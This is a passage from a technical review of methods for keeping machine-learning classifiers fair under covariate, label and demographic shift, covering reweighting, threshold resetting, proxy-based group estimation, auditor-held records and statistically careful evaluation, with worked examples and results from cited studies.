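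The same paper warns that a poor baseline can hide the accuracy lost to a fairness penalty. In another test, with 5% women among 1,000 training records, a model with a demographic parity penalty was 76.2% accurate, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training, so the penalty seemed to raise accuracy by 1.4 points. But reweighting without a penalty gave 77.5%, so the penalty actually lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. These accuracies are hard to reconcile with the first test, where ordinary training on 1,000 records with even fewer women reached 82.3%. The advice to compare fairness methods with a reweighted baseline is sensible whatever the exact figures.

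### Robust training against the worst plausible labels

*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that makes less confident predictions where source data are scarce. It needs labelled source data and unlabelled target data, with group membership recorded in both. The predictor is trained against an adversary that labels the target examples to make the predictor perform as badly as possible, but the adversary's labelling rule must reproduce certain averages from the labelled source data.

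Without a fairness term, the solution is

P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(source density / target density × θ · x)

where θ stands for the weights that training sets. The ratio is the importance weight turned upside down, so it shrinks where source data are rare. If θ · x is 2, the predicted probability is 0.88 for a person who is equally common in both domains. It is 0.55 for someone ten times as common in the target, and 0.50 for someone whom the source never contained.

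The full method adds a penalty on the equal opportunity gap. Measuring that gap requires target labels, which are unavailable, so the method estimates it from the adversary's labels and searches for the penalty weight that brings the estimate to zero. The real gap can differ from the estimate because the adversary's labels are hypothetical.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on four small datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records. They created covariate shifts of three strengths by sampling people unevenly along the direction in which the features varied most. The method had the lowest average equal opportunity gap in 10 of the 12 settings, compared with six alternatives, including fair training on importance-weighted data. In four of those 10, it also matched or beat the best alternative on prediction error. Hardt and colleagues' threshold method, fitted to the source data,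 became less fair on COMPAS and German credit as the shift grew.

The method's weak point is the density ratio. On data about drug use, the results were sensitive to the ratio's accuracy when the shift was mild. Rezaei and colleagues estimated densities from the two directions of greatest variation in the data, and they had used one of those directions to create the shift. A developer facing a real shift would not know in advance which directions it affected.

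### Remove features whose meaning changes

A developer who expects a particular change can remove the features it affects, even before any target data exist. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* gives the example of a flu model that uses age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Some sites take patients' temperatures, while others ask patients to report their own, so the same reading means different things. The proposed method uses a causal graph to find features that satisfy two conditions:

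- Once the model has these features, knowing the domain adds nothing to the prediction of the label.
- The features meet the condition for a stable gap that Schrouff and colleagues used. For equalized odds, their distribution in each group-label cell must be the same in both domains.

In the flu example, age group and exposure qualify, but temperature doesn't. The developer then trains on the remaining features with an ordinary fairness constraint on the source data. If unlabelled target data are available, importance weights can correct the prediction loss, while the fairness constraint needs no weights.

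In simulations of the flu example, dropping temperature kept accuracy stable under a large shift but made the model less fair. Adding the constraint made it fair again with little loss of accuracy. Under a small shift, dropping temperature reduced accuracy unnecessarily.

The researchers also trained a model to diagnose acute kidney injury from about 24,000 intensive care records. They reduced women's share of the source data from 40% to 25% and deleted the results of one blood test for half of the target patients. Leaving that test out of the model improved predictions for the target patients. The fairness constraint then cut the largest violation of equalized odds by 47% and lowered average precision by 0.8%. The researchers acknowledge that deleting test results mixes the problem of adapting to a new domain with that of handling missing data.

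The conditions are strict and mainly permit changes in group sizes and in features the model can do without. If a direct cause of the disease becomes more common, the method may find no suitable features and return no model. Nobody can test the conditions for equalized odds without target labels, so the method's reliability depends on the accuracy of the causal graph.

### Certify a model for a range of populations

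*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* introduced Shifty, a method for changes in the proportions of a single attribute, such as race or sex. It assumes that the distribution of all other variables within each group stays the same. The user specifies a limit on the fairness gap, an acceptable probability of exceeding it, and either the attribute's new proportions or a range for them. Shifty trains a candidate model on part of the source data and tests it on the rest, as FRG does for representations. It returns the model only if a confidence bound on the gap stays within the limit for all the specified proportions. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

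Suppose a model accepts 31% of men regardless of race, 40% of white women and 20% of Black women. If 55% of the women are white, the model also accepts 31% of women, so there is no demographic parity gap between the sexes. If the white share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, the acceptance rate for women could range from 28% to 34%, so the test must allow for a gap of 0.03, plus sampling error.

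The original paper reported that Shifty, given enough data, provided reliable guarantees without losing accuracy. A different group, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), reran the experiments in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. They confirmed the guarantee but could not confirm that Shifty lost no accuracy. Accuracy was hard to compare because Shifty and the other methods used different classifiers and optimisers. They also reused the original code and datasets, so their study doesn't test the method on new kinds of data.

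### Reset thresholds with TAP-GPPS

When prevalence changes within groups, equalized odds survives but demographic parity usually doesn't. Asiaee and Aryan's method for restoring parity, TAP-GPPS, assumes group-conditional label shift and leaves the trained model alone. It has five steps:

1. Calibrate the source model within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 0.30 are positive.
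2. Estimate each group's prevalence in the unlabelled target data. One way is the formula from the diagnostic procedure, which uses the acceptance rate and the source error rates. Another is to guess the prevalence, correct the scores for that guess and take their average as the next guess, repeating until it settles.
3. Correct every score for the new prevalence.
4. For each of several acceptance rates, find the threshold in each group that produces that rate on the target data.
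5. Keep the acceptance rate with the lowest estimated error. In each group, the estimate is p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the new prevalence and the error rates come from the source.

The correction in step 3 multiplies the odds that a person is positive:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old prevalence)

If prevalence rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the odds rise from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3. Multiplying each person's odds by 7/3 changes a score of 0.30 to 0.50 and a score of 0.60 to 0.78.

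Asiaee and Aryan tested the method on synthetic data with two groups. Prevalence rose from 0.3 to 0.5 in one group and fell from 0.5 to 0.3 in the other. The equalized odds gap in the table is the sum of the two differences.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Gap in positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
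| New thresholds, uncorrected scores | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TAP-GPPS | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |

Correcting the scores made almost no difference to parity. The correction keeps everyone in a group in the same order, so accepting the top 31% selects the same people with or without it. It can affect only the choice of acceptance rate in step 5, so a developer who already knows what share of people to accept can skip steps 1 to 3. The developer can then equalize acceptance rates without assuming a particular kind of shift, because they can measure the rates directly on the unlabelled target data. The error estimate in step 5 still requires that assumption.

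On census records resampled to change the prevalences, TAP-GPPS reduced accuracy more when the groups' target prevalences were further apart. With target prevalences of 0.15 and 0.40, it cut the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. With prevalences of 0.20 and 0.25, it cut the gap from 0.149 to 0.004, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. On the synthetic data, about 500 unlabelled people per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05. As in the forecasting tests, all these data satisfied the assumption by design. The legal objections to separate thresholds also apply to TAP-GPPS.

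### What equal acceptance costs in the screening example

In the screening example, group 1's prevalence rose from 0.30 to 0.50, which raised its acceptance rate to 0.45, while group 0's acceptance rate stayed at 0.31. If a stricter threshold gives group 1 a true positive rate of 0.58 and a false positive rate of 0.04, its acceptance rate becomes 0.50 × 0.58 + 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.31, which restores demographic parity.

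| Measure | Group 0 | Group 1, old threshold | Group 1, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.774 | 0.889 | 0.935 |
| Sick people missed, per 1,000 | 60 | 100 | 210 |

The stricter threshold creates an equal opportunity gap of 0.22. The model now misses 110 more sick people in the group where the disease has become more common. When prevalence differs between groups, no threshold can equalize both error rates and acceptance rates unless the model does no better than chance.

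Relaxing group 0's threshold can also achieve parity. If that gave a true positive rate of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.24, group 0's acceptance rate would rise to 0.45. For every 1,000 people in that group, the model would find 42 more sick people and send 98 more healthy people for a follow-up test. The equal opportunity gap would be 0.14, but nobody would lose a test. A clinic might accept this, but only if it could run more tests.

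Setting thresholds for accuracy would move group 1's threshold in the opposite direction from setting them for parity. If the clinic tests everyone whose chance of disease is at least 50%, then by the corrected scores it should now test people in group 1 with an old score of 0.30. That would raise the group's acceptance rate above 0.45 and change its error rates, so equalized odds would fail as well.

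The clinic therefore has to choose a criterion before it chooses thresholds. For a screening test with reliable diagnoses, equalized odds is the better choice, since a sick person's chance of detection shouldn't depend on their group. Under that criterion, the clinic would leave the thresholds unchanged after this kind of shift. Demographic parity makes more sense when the labels reflect unequal treatment, as when an employer's records of "good" hires come from biased managers. Equal error rates measured against such labels would preserve the bias, and a rise in the recorded share of good hires might reflect a change in the managers' judgements rather than in the applicants.

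## Adapt when group membership is not recorded

Separate thresholds, like most of the methods above, require group records from the target domain, and these are often missing. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, point out that American credit card companies must show that they don't discriminate by race but generally may not ask applicants their race. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that France collects no racial statistics. Even where asking is legal, people may decline to answer. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, give the example of applicants who hide their gender when the other gender dominates a field.

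The choice of method depends on where group records do exist.

| Group records | Target labels | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | No | Reweight the source data to bring the groups' prevalences together |
| Source only | Yes | Train a group predictor at the source and apply it to the target |
| Target only | No | Learn from source labels and reduce the gap in target scores |
| Held by an auditor | Yes | Exchange parts of a model instead of records |
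| Nowhere | Yes | Protect the worst-served examples |

### Reweight the source when one domain lacks group records

In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) proposed one method for when group membership is recorded only in the source data and another for when it is recorded only in the target data. Both methods assume covariate shift, aim for demographic parity and build on the importance weights described in the previous section.

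When only the source has group records, prevalence-constrained covariate shift (PCCS) looks for new weights w that minimise

sum over source examples of |w − importance weight|

while keeping the groups' weighted prevalences within δ of each other. Each group's total weight stays fixed. Suppose every importance weight is 1, and two groups of 100 people have 50 and 30 positives. With δ = 0.05, one solution gives the second group's positives a weight of 1.5 and its negatives a weight of about 0.79. They then count as 45 and 55 people, so the prevalences are 0.50 and 0.45. A model trained on these data has less reason to score the groups differently.

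Importance weights make the distribution of features within each group match the target's only if people with the same features are equally likely to belong to that group in both domains. For example, if part-time workers are mostly women in the source domain but not in the target, PCCS may correct for the wrong difference.

When only the target has group records, the developer can measure the gap in scores there without any labels. Target-fair covariate shift (TFCS) minimises

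importance-weighted prediction loss at the source + λ × squared gap in mean scores at the target

It trains a model, calculates how slightly increasing each source example's weight would change this total, adjusts the weights and repeats. A developer who can edit the training loss could instead minimise the same total directly, as with the fairness penalties described earlier.

Coston and colleagues tested both methods with logistic regression. The first test used an American survey of medical spending to predict whether a person's yearly healthcare cost more than the national median of $1,272. The source was people earning less than $21,000 a year, and the target was everyone else. The second test predicted loan repayment for a mobile-phone lender expanding from one East African country to another, using data modelled on a real lender's records. The table gives the largest demographic parity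 gap between any two of four groups, defined by race and gender in the first test and by age and gender in the second.

| Method | Health costs, AUC | Largest gap, points | Loans, AUC | Largest gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled target data | 0.800 | 27.7 | 0.658 | 14.5 |
| Unchanged source model | 0.799 | 30.2 | 0.642 | 8.1 |
| Importance weights only | 0.786 | 21.1 | 0.639 | 7.2 |
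| PCCS | 0.788 | 14.3 | 0.630 | 3.3 |
| TFCS | 0.708 | 3.4 | 0.639 | 4.4 |

In the health-cost data, TFCS nearly closed the gap in acceptance rates, but the AUC fell by 0.09. Coston and colleagues set λ to 100 to show how far the gap could fall. High costs were 35 percentage points more common among white women than among Black men in the target, so equal acceptance rates meant ignoring a large real difference. In the loan data, the largest difference in prevalence was 9 percentage points, and parity lowered the AUC only slightly. The tests measured only demographic parity, so they don't show the effect on equalized odds.

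### Carry a group predictor to the target

If the target has labels but no group records, a developer can estimate each person's group. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation*, introduced FairDA, which trains two adversaries:

1. An encoder and a classifier learn to predict the sensitive attribute from source records.
2. The first adversary aligns the encoder's output across the two domains, as in ordinary domain adaptation, so that the group predictor also works on the target.
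3. The predictor assigns an estimated group to each person in the target.
4. A second encoder and classifier learn the task from target labels, while the second adversary works like LAFTR's, but with the estimated group.

Each of the six experiments split one dataset into a source and a target. The table shows demographic parity gaps in the target. ARL uses no records of group membership.

| Data and attribute | Source → target | Ordinary training | FairDA | ARL |
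|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | Under 24 → 24 and over | 0.128 | 0.050 | 0.109 |
| COMPAS, race | Under 24 → 24 and over | 0.141 | 0.085 | 0.165 |
| Adult, sex | Other workers → private sector | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.142 |
| Adult, sex | United States → other countries | 0.107 | 0.085 | 0.142 |
| Toxic comments, race | Earlier → later | 0.108 | 0.085 | 0.113 |
| CelebA, sex | Young → not young | 0.132 | 0.104 | 0.291 |

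FairDA also reduced the equal opportunity gap in all six experiments. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.2 points in five of them and by 6.4 points on COMPAS with race. In the first experiment, a version without the first adversary still cut the demographic parity gap to 0.062, so most of the benefit came from applying the source predictor to the target. No comparison method used the true target groups, so the tests don't measure how much errors in the estimated groups reduced fairness.

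Liang and colleagues prove that parity between the estimated groups implies parity between the real ones under two conditions. The estimate must carry some information about the real group, and within each real group it must be unrelated to the representation that the task classifier uses. Their formula for the first condition is too weak, because random guesses would satisfy it if 80% of people belonged to one group. They argue that separate encoders make the second condition reasonable, but both encoders receive the same records, so the same features can affect both the estimated group and the decision.

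For example, suppose a predictor estimates each person's group from their neighbourhood. Group 0 makes up 70 of the 100 residents in one neighbourhood and 30 of the 100 in another, so the predictor assigns everyone in the first to group 0 and everyone in the second to group 1. A model accepts 42 members of group 0 and 8 of group 1 in the first neighbourhood, and 18 members of group 0 and 32 of group 1 in the second. It accepts 50 people in each neighbourhood, so the estimated groups have equal acceptance rates, but the real rates are 60% for group 0 and 40% for group 1.

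A predictor of group membership trained in one domain works best in another when the two domains are similar. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) trained gender predictors on synthetic sentences and generated descriptions of people, then used them to make a classifier of real biographies fairer. When the training data was similar to the biographies, the results were comparable to those from a predictor trained on the biographies themselves.

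Ignoring uncertain predictions of group membership may also help. In *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023) apply the fairness constraint only to people whose group the predictor can identify confidently. On five datasets, this gave better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than using every prediction, and on most of them it also beat using the true groups. They suggest that a model can't easily discriminate against people whose group is hard to infer. But if it does treat them worse, the constraint won't detect it.

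An experiment with FairSplit also suggests that leaving a group label blank is better than filling it in wrongly. When Shkabrii and colleagues predicted attractiveness in CelebA, getting 10% of the gender labels wrong widened the demographic parity gap about as much as removing 30% of them.

### How proxy errors distort a measured gap

An estimated group, or proxy, also distorts measurement. Suppose two equally large groups have acceptance rates of 0.50 and 0.30, and the proxy mislabels 20% of each at random. The measured rates are

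0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34

so a gap of 0.20 looks like 0.12. More generally, when errors are random within each group,

measured gap = true gap × (share of group 0 labels that are right + share of group 1 labels that are right − 1)

Here the multiplier is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If group 1 is only 10% of the population and the error rate stays the same, the proxy assigns 260 of every 1,000 people to group 1, but only 80 of them belong there. The multiplier falls to about 0.28, so the true gap of 0.20 appears as about 0.06. A developer who knows how often the proxy is right in the target domain can divide the measured gap by the multiplier to recover the true gap.

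*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) advises trusting a direct proxy measurement only if the proxy is accurate and the true fairness gap is small. The second condition is hard to check because the true gap is what the developer is trying to measure.

Errors in the proxy can exaggerate a gap when they are related to the decision. Chen, Kallus and colleagues keep the mix of residents from the neighbourhood example but have the lender approve everyone in the first neighbourhood, where incomes are high, and nobody in the second. The proxy then counts approved members of group 1 as group 0 and rejected members of group 0 as group 1. Real approval rates of 70% and 30% appear as 100% and 0%, which widens the gap from 40 to 100 percentage points.

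American regulators used a proxy for race, built from surnames and addresses, to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. Later studies found that the method tended to overstate disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues examined about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had stated their race. A proxy based on location overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Keeping only confident predictions increased the overstatement, although doing so can help in training. A 90% confidence cutoff left 63% of applicants unclassified.

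Their alternative counts each person partly in each group, according to the proxy's probabilities. In the lending example, everyone in the first neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, which gives the correct gap of 0.40. But this method understated the gaps in the mortgage data. It is accurate only if decisions don't depend on group among people with the same proxy features. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) stresses that more data doesn't remove the bias when this condition fails.

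For a machine-learning model, the condition holds if the proxy uses all of the model's inputs, because those inputs determine the decision. If the proxy is used to measure a true positive rate, it must also use the true label. Its probabilities must also be correct for the target population, and they may not be if the proxy was trained on source data.

### Let an auditor keep the group records

Sometimes an auditor holds group records that the developer is not allowed to see. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that imputed race makes regression estimates mix the effects of different groups, and suggests trusted outside auditors as an alternative to proxies.

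Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, tested ways for an auditor to help with training too. The developer has images with task labels, the auditor has similar images with gender labels, and both have the same frozen image model. They exchange only LoRA adapters, the small weight corrections described earlier, and keep their data and final classifiers private. The researchers compared three protocols:

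- **Unlearning:** The auditor trains an adapter to predict gender. The developer subtracts a multiple of it from the model, then trains a task adapter.
- **Adversarial training:** The two take turns. The auditor trains its adapter to make gender harder to predict, and the developer trains the task adapter. The final model uses both.
- **Orthogonality:** The auditor again trains a gender adapter. The developer penalises overlap between it and the task adapter, and deploys only the task adapter.

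They tested the protocols on nine tasks, one from UTKFace and eight from CelebA, with three runs of each. The table shows equal opportunity gaps between men and women for four of the tasks.

| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Unlearning | Adversarial | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.433 | 0.429 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Blond hair | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.157 | 0.158 |
| Attractive | 0.264 | 0.258 | 0.265 | 0.248 |
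| Over 40 (UTKFace) | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.057 | 0.076 |

Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that orthogonality consistently reduces bias, but it made a large improvement on only one task, recognising baldness. The ordinary model labelled only about 0.03% of women as bald, so the women's true positive rate depends on a handful of images. On the other eight tasks, orthogonality changed the equal opportunity gap by at most 0.016. It changed the demographic parity gap by at most 0.004 on any task and slightly improved accuracy on most tasks.

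Adversarial training reduced the demographic parity gap on five of nine tasks, for example from 0.469 to 0.402 for predicting attractiveness, but lowered accuracy on all nine. For predicting baldness, it cut the positive predictive value from 58% to 30%.

Anyone who reproduces the orthogonality method should check its penalty, because the products of orthogonal adapters should be zero, but the printed formula penalises their distance from the identity matrix, which would encourage overlap. The exchange also lacks a formal privacy guarantee, since an adapter trained to predict gender contains information about gender. Kamalaruban and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about individuals, for later work. The auditor's and developer's images came from similar distributions, so the tests don't show whether an auditor's adapter would help in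 a different domain.

### Protect the worst-served examples without group records

When group membership is not recorded anywhere, a developer can give more weight to the examples that the model predicts poorly. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains a second network to find these examples and increase their weight. This aims to raise accuracy for the worst-served group, whichever group that is.

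That does not necessarily produce parity between named groups. Suppose there are 300 sick people in each of two groups, and a model misses 40 in group 0 and 80 in group 1. After training with more weight on the missed cases, the model finds 30 more in group 0, where the missed cases are unusual but recognisable, and only 10 more in group 1, where the records lack a useful test result. Both groups are better off, but the equal opportunity gap grows from 0.13 to 0.20. Demographic parity is even less likely when prevalence differs between the groups.

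ARL increased the demographic parity gap in five of Liang and colleagues' six experiments and the equal opportunity gap in three. On CelebA, the demographic parity gap more than doubled and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 80.1%. The experiments didn't test whether ARL achieves its own aim, but they show that it can't replace a method designed for parity. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn that the "worst-off group" may consist mostly of misclassified examples, and that focusing on them makes a model sensitive to outliers. Some of those examples may be mislabeled.

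Another option is to learn the groups along with the model. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* does this by assigning people to separate classifiers, and it proves a limit on how much worse these can perform than classifiers built on the real groups. The limit depends on how much the learned groups differ from the real ones. A developer can't calculate that difference without group records, so even this method needs a sample of people whose groups are known.

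## Measure parity in the target domain

Any of the methods above can fail in a new population, so even when results at the source are good, the developer has to measure parity in the new population, on people with recorded groups and true labels. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models' specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly clear) fell by up to 24% at outside sites. The review covers overall performance, which can hide a larger loss in one group.

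### An evaluation procedure

1. Divide the labelled target data into three parts: one for adapting the model, one for choosing between versions and one for the final test. Keep all of a person's records in the same part.
2. Choose the parity measure, the largest acceptable gap and the lowest acceptable rate for any group. Fix the decision threshold before opening the test data, because a threshold so strict that it flags nobody also has no gap.
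3. Test the unadapted source model and a model trained only on target data alongside the adapted one.
4. For every model and group, report the number of positives and negatives, the acceptance rate, the true and false positive rates and the positive predictive value, as well as the gaps.
5. Train each adapted model with several random seeds.
6. Give a confidence interval for every gap and for every difference between models.

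The comparisons in step 3 measure different things. Suppose the equal opportunity gap is 0.12 for the unadapted model, 0.06 for the adapted one and 0.05 for the model trained only on target data. Adaptation halved the gap, but starting from the source model did not improve parity, so the source model is worth reusing only if it improves accuracy.

Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the fairness gap depends on chance, such as the order of the training examples. Three seeds are common but give a wide confidence interval. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, the 95% interval for its average is about ±0.05 with three seeds and ±0.014 with ten. More seeds don't make up for a small test set, because every run is tested on the same people.

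### Work out the sampling error of the gap

With n₀ and n₁ for the numbers of people in each group whose true label is positive, the standard error of the equal opportunity gap is

√(TPR₀ × (1 − TPR₀) / n₀ + TPR₁ × (1 − TPR₁) / n₁)

If both rates are near 0.80, and the test set has 1,000 positives from the majority and 100 from the minority, the standard error of the difference between the rates is √(0.16 / 1,000 + 0.16 / 100) = 0.042. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured difference, or about ±0.08.

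| Minority positives | Majority positives | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | ±0.082 |
| 100 | 10,000 | ±0.079 |
| 400 | 1,000 | ±0.046 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.035 |

Labeling ten times as many majority positives hardly improves the estimate of the gap, so a developer with a limited budget should label more people from the minority. With the numbers in the first row, a measured gap of 0.05 is compatible with a true gap of zero or of 0.13. To show that the true gap is below 0.10, the developer would have to measure a gap below about 0.02.

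Comparing more groups tends to widen the gap that chance alone produces between the highest and lowest measured rates. If six groups each have 100 positives and a true positive rate of 0.80, that gap will average about 0.10. A reported "worst-case gap" therefore needs an uncertainty interval calculated for that measure.

The formula assumes independent examples, which is wrong when one patient has several images. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, sampled 15,000 patients with 44,622 chest X-rays, about three per patient. If a model were either right on all three of a patient's images or wrong on all three, the interval would need to be about 1.7 times as wide as the formula gives. They instead used a bootstrap, in which they drew patients at random with replacement, kept each patient's images together, recalculated the gap and repeated this 500 times. The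 middle 95% of the 500 gaps gives an interval.

A developer comparing two models should use the same resampled people for both, as *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) does. Suppose that, of 100 sick people in the minority, the old model detects 80 and the adapted model detects 85. If the adapted model finds seven people the old model missed and misses two the old model found, the detection rate improves by 0.05 ± 0.06. Treating the results as if they came from different people would widen the margin to ±0.10.

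### Gaps that close because one group does worse

The gap between two groups shrinks by the same amount whether the worse-served group's rate rises or the better-served group's rate falls. Raising a rate requires better information about the people the model gets wrong, but a model can lower one just by making more mistakes. A training method that rewards small gaps may therefore lower the better-served group's rate, which critics call levelling down.

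In this example, each group has 300 sick people.

| Model | True positive rate, group 0 | True positive rate, group 1 | Gap | Sick people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 120 |
| Adapted, version A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 150 |
| Adapted, version B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 90 |

Version A has the smallest gap, but it misses 30 more sick people than the unadapted model and benefits neither group. Version B leaves a gap but serves both groups better. Reporting only the gap, or the gap with overall accuracy, would not show which group had become worse off. False positive rates need the same check, because a model can raise a group's true positive rate by flagging more people.

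Lowering a better-served group's rate may sometimes be acceptable, for instance when both groups compete for a fixed number of places. In diagnosis, a correct result for one patient doesn't prevent a correct result for another, so it makes sense to reject any version that lowers a group's rate by more than sampling error could explain, unless another benefit justifies the drop.

### Choose a model without using the test data

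Picking the best of many λ values or checkpoints on the test data can understate the gap considerably. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true gap of 0.10, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.042. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average about 0.035. Errors on the same test set are partly shared, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours the method with the most settings to try. Choosing the λ value or checkpoint on the second part of the target data, then measuring the gap once on the third part, avoids this bias.

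If no target labels can be set aside for model selection, the developer must choose a model using source data. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach fairly when they evaluated *RED-Sphere*, a method for diagnosing eye disease. They trained and selected every model on white patients alone, and used the Asian and Black patients only for the final test. RED-Sphere raised macro-F1, a score averaged over diagnoses, in all 20 comparisons on those patients. This shows better performance on unseen populations, but macro-F1 doesn't measure the gaps between groups.

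If the source data come from several hospitals, the developer can also hold out each hospital in turn and choose the settings that work best on average across the held-out hospitals. This tests transfer directly, although the real target may differ from the source hospitals more than they differ from one another.

### Yang and colleagues' test across hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used six collections of chest X-rays and found that the rule of picking the model with the smallest fairness gap on source data often fails.

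| Dataset | Location | Images | Attributes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | Age, sex, race |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | Age, sex, race |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | Age, sex |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | Age, sex |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | Age, sex |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | Age, sex |

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on the other five datasets. The four tasks were detecting an enlarged heart, detecting fluid around the lungs, detecting a collapsed lung, and recognising X-rays with no abnormal finding. For each task and attribute, they compared ordinary training with resampling, group DRO, two adversarial methods and a method that averages weights over training. They measured underdiagnosis, which is the false negative rate for the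 three diseases and the false positive rate for "no finding", because a false positive there means that a sick person is labelled healthy.

In the source domain, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the false negative rate differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and adversarial training could close that gap with a similar AUC. However, models with smaller gaps in the "no finding" task tended to have larger calibration differences between groups.

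Models with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but gaps between groups were much less predictable. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the gap across age groups in Boston and the same gap elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting a collapsed lung, with groups defined by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so the fairest models in Boston tended to be among the less fair ones elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5. Picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston was therefore unreliable in half of the combinations and reasonable in the rest.

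To find out which group caused a change, Yang and colleagues split the gap into parts:

target gap = source gap + change in group 1's rate − change in group 0's rate

In one case, when an ordinary "no finding" model trained on CheXpert was moved to MIMIC-CXR, the gap between women and men in how often it called sick people healthy grew from 0.1 to 3.2 points. The rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The model became worse for both, but the larger increase for women suggests looking for the cause in what changed for them. A developer can use the same calculation to detect levelling down by comparing each group's rate before and after adaptation instead of between domains.

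### Their rule for choosing a model

Yang and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing a model with source data alone. The most successful used the amount of demographic information in the model's representation:

1. Discard any model whose AUC on source validation data is more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model.
2. Freeze each remaining model's representation and train a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from it.
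3. Choose the model for which that classifier is least accurate.

They tested the rules in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, each time comparing the chosen model's gap with the smallest gap any model achieved on the outside data. On average, this rule came closer to the smallest gap than choosing by the source gap did. Among the training methods, the adversarial one that hides group membership from the whole representation had the smallest average gap outside Boston. A possible reason is that the "no finding" models that encoded age more strongly also had larger age gaps at the source (correlation 0.82).

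The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. No rank test on 42 results per rule could produce a value that small, so it seems to come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples for each rule. If so, more resamples would shrink it further without any new data. Race appears in only eight of the 42 combinations, all on CheXpert. Yang and colleagues also chose decision thresholds separately for each dataset, which a hospital can't do without labelled local data.

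### When less demographic information makes gaps wider

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues challenged the idea that a model should encode as little about demographics as possible. When prevalence differs between groups, giving the whole representation the same distribution in both enforces demographic parity but generally violates equalized odds. It also limits accuracy. If prevalences are 0.30 and 0.50 and acceptance rates are equal, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.20.

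They compared this with a weaker requirement, that the representation look the same among people with the same true label. On most of the datasets below, they removed half of the positives from the group with the lower prevalence to widen the difference in prevalence between groups. On the X-rays, they removed half of the women with positive labels. The figures are equalized odds gaps, averaged over three seeds.

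| Data | Ordinary training | Same representation for everyone | Same representation within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan, credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| CheXpert, fluid in the lungs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CheXpert, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

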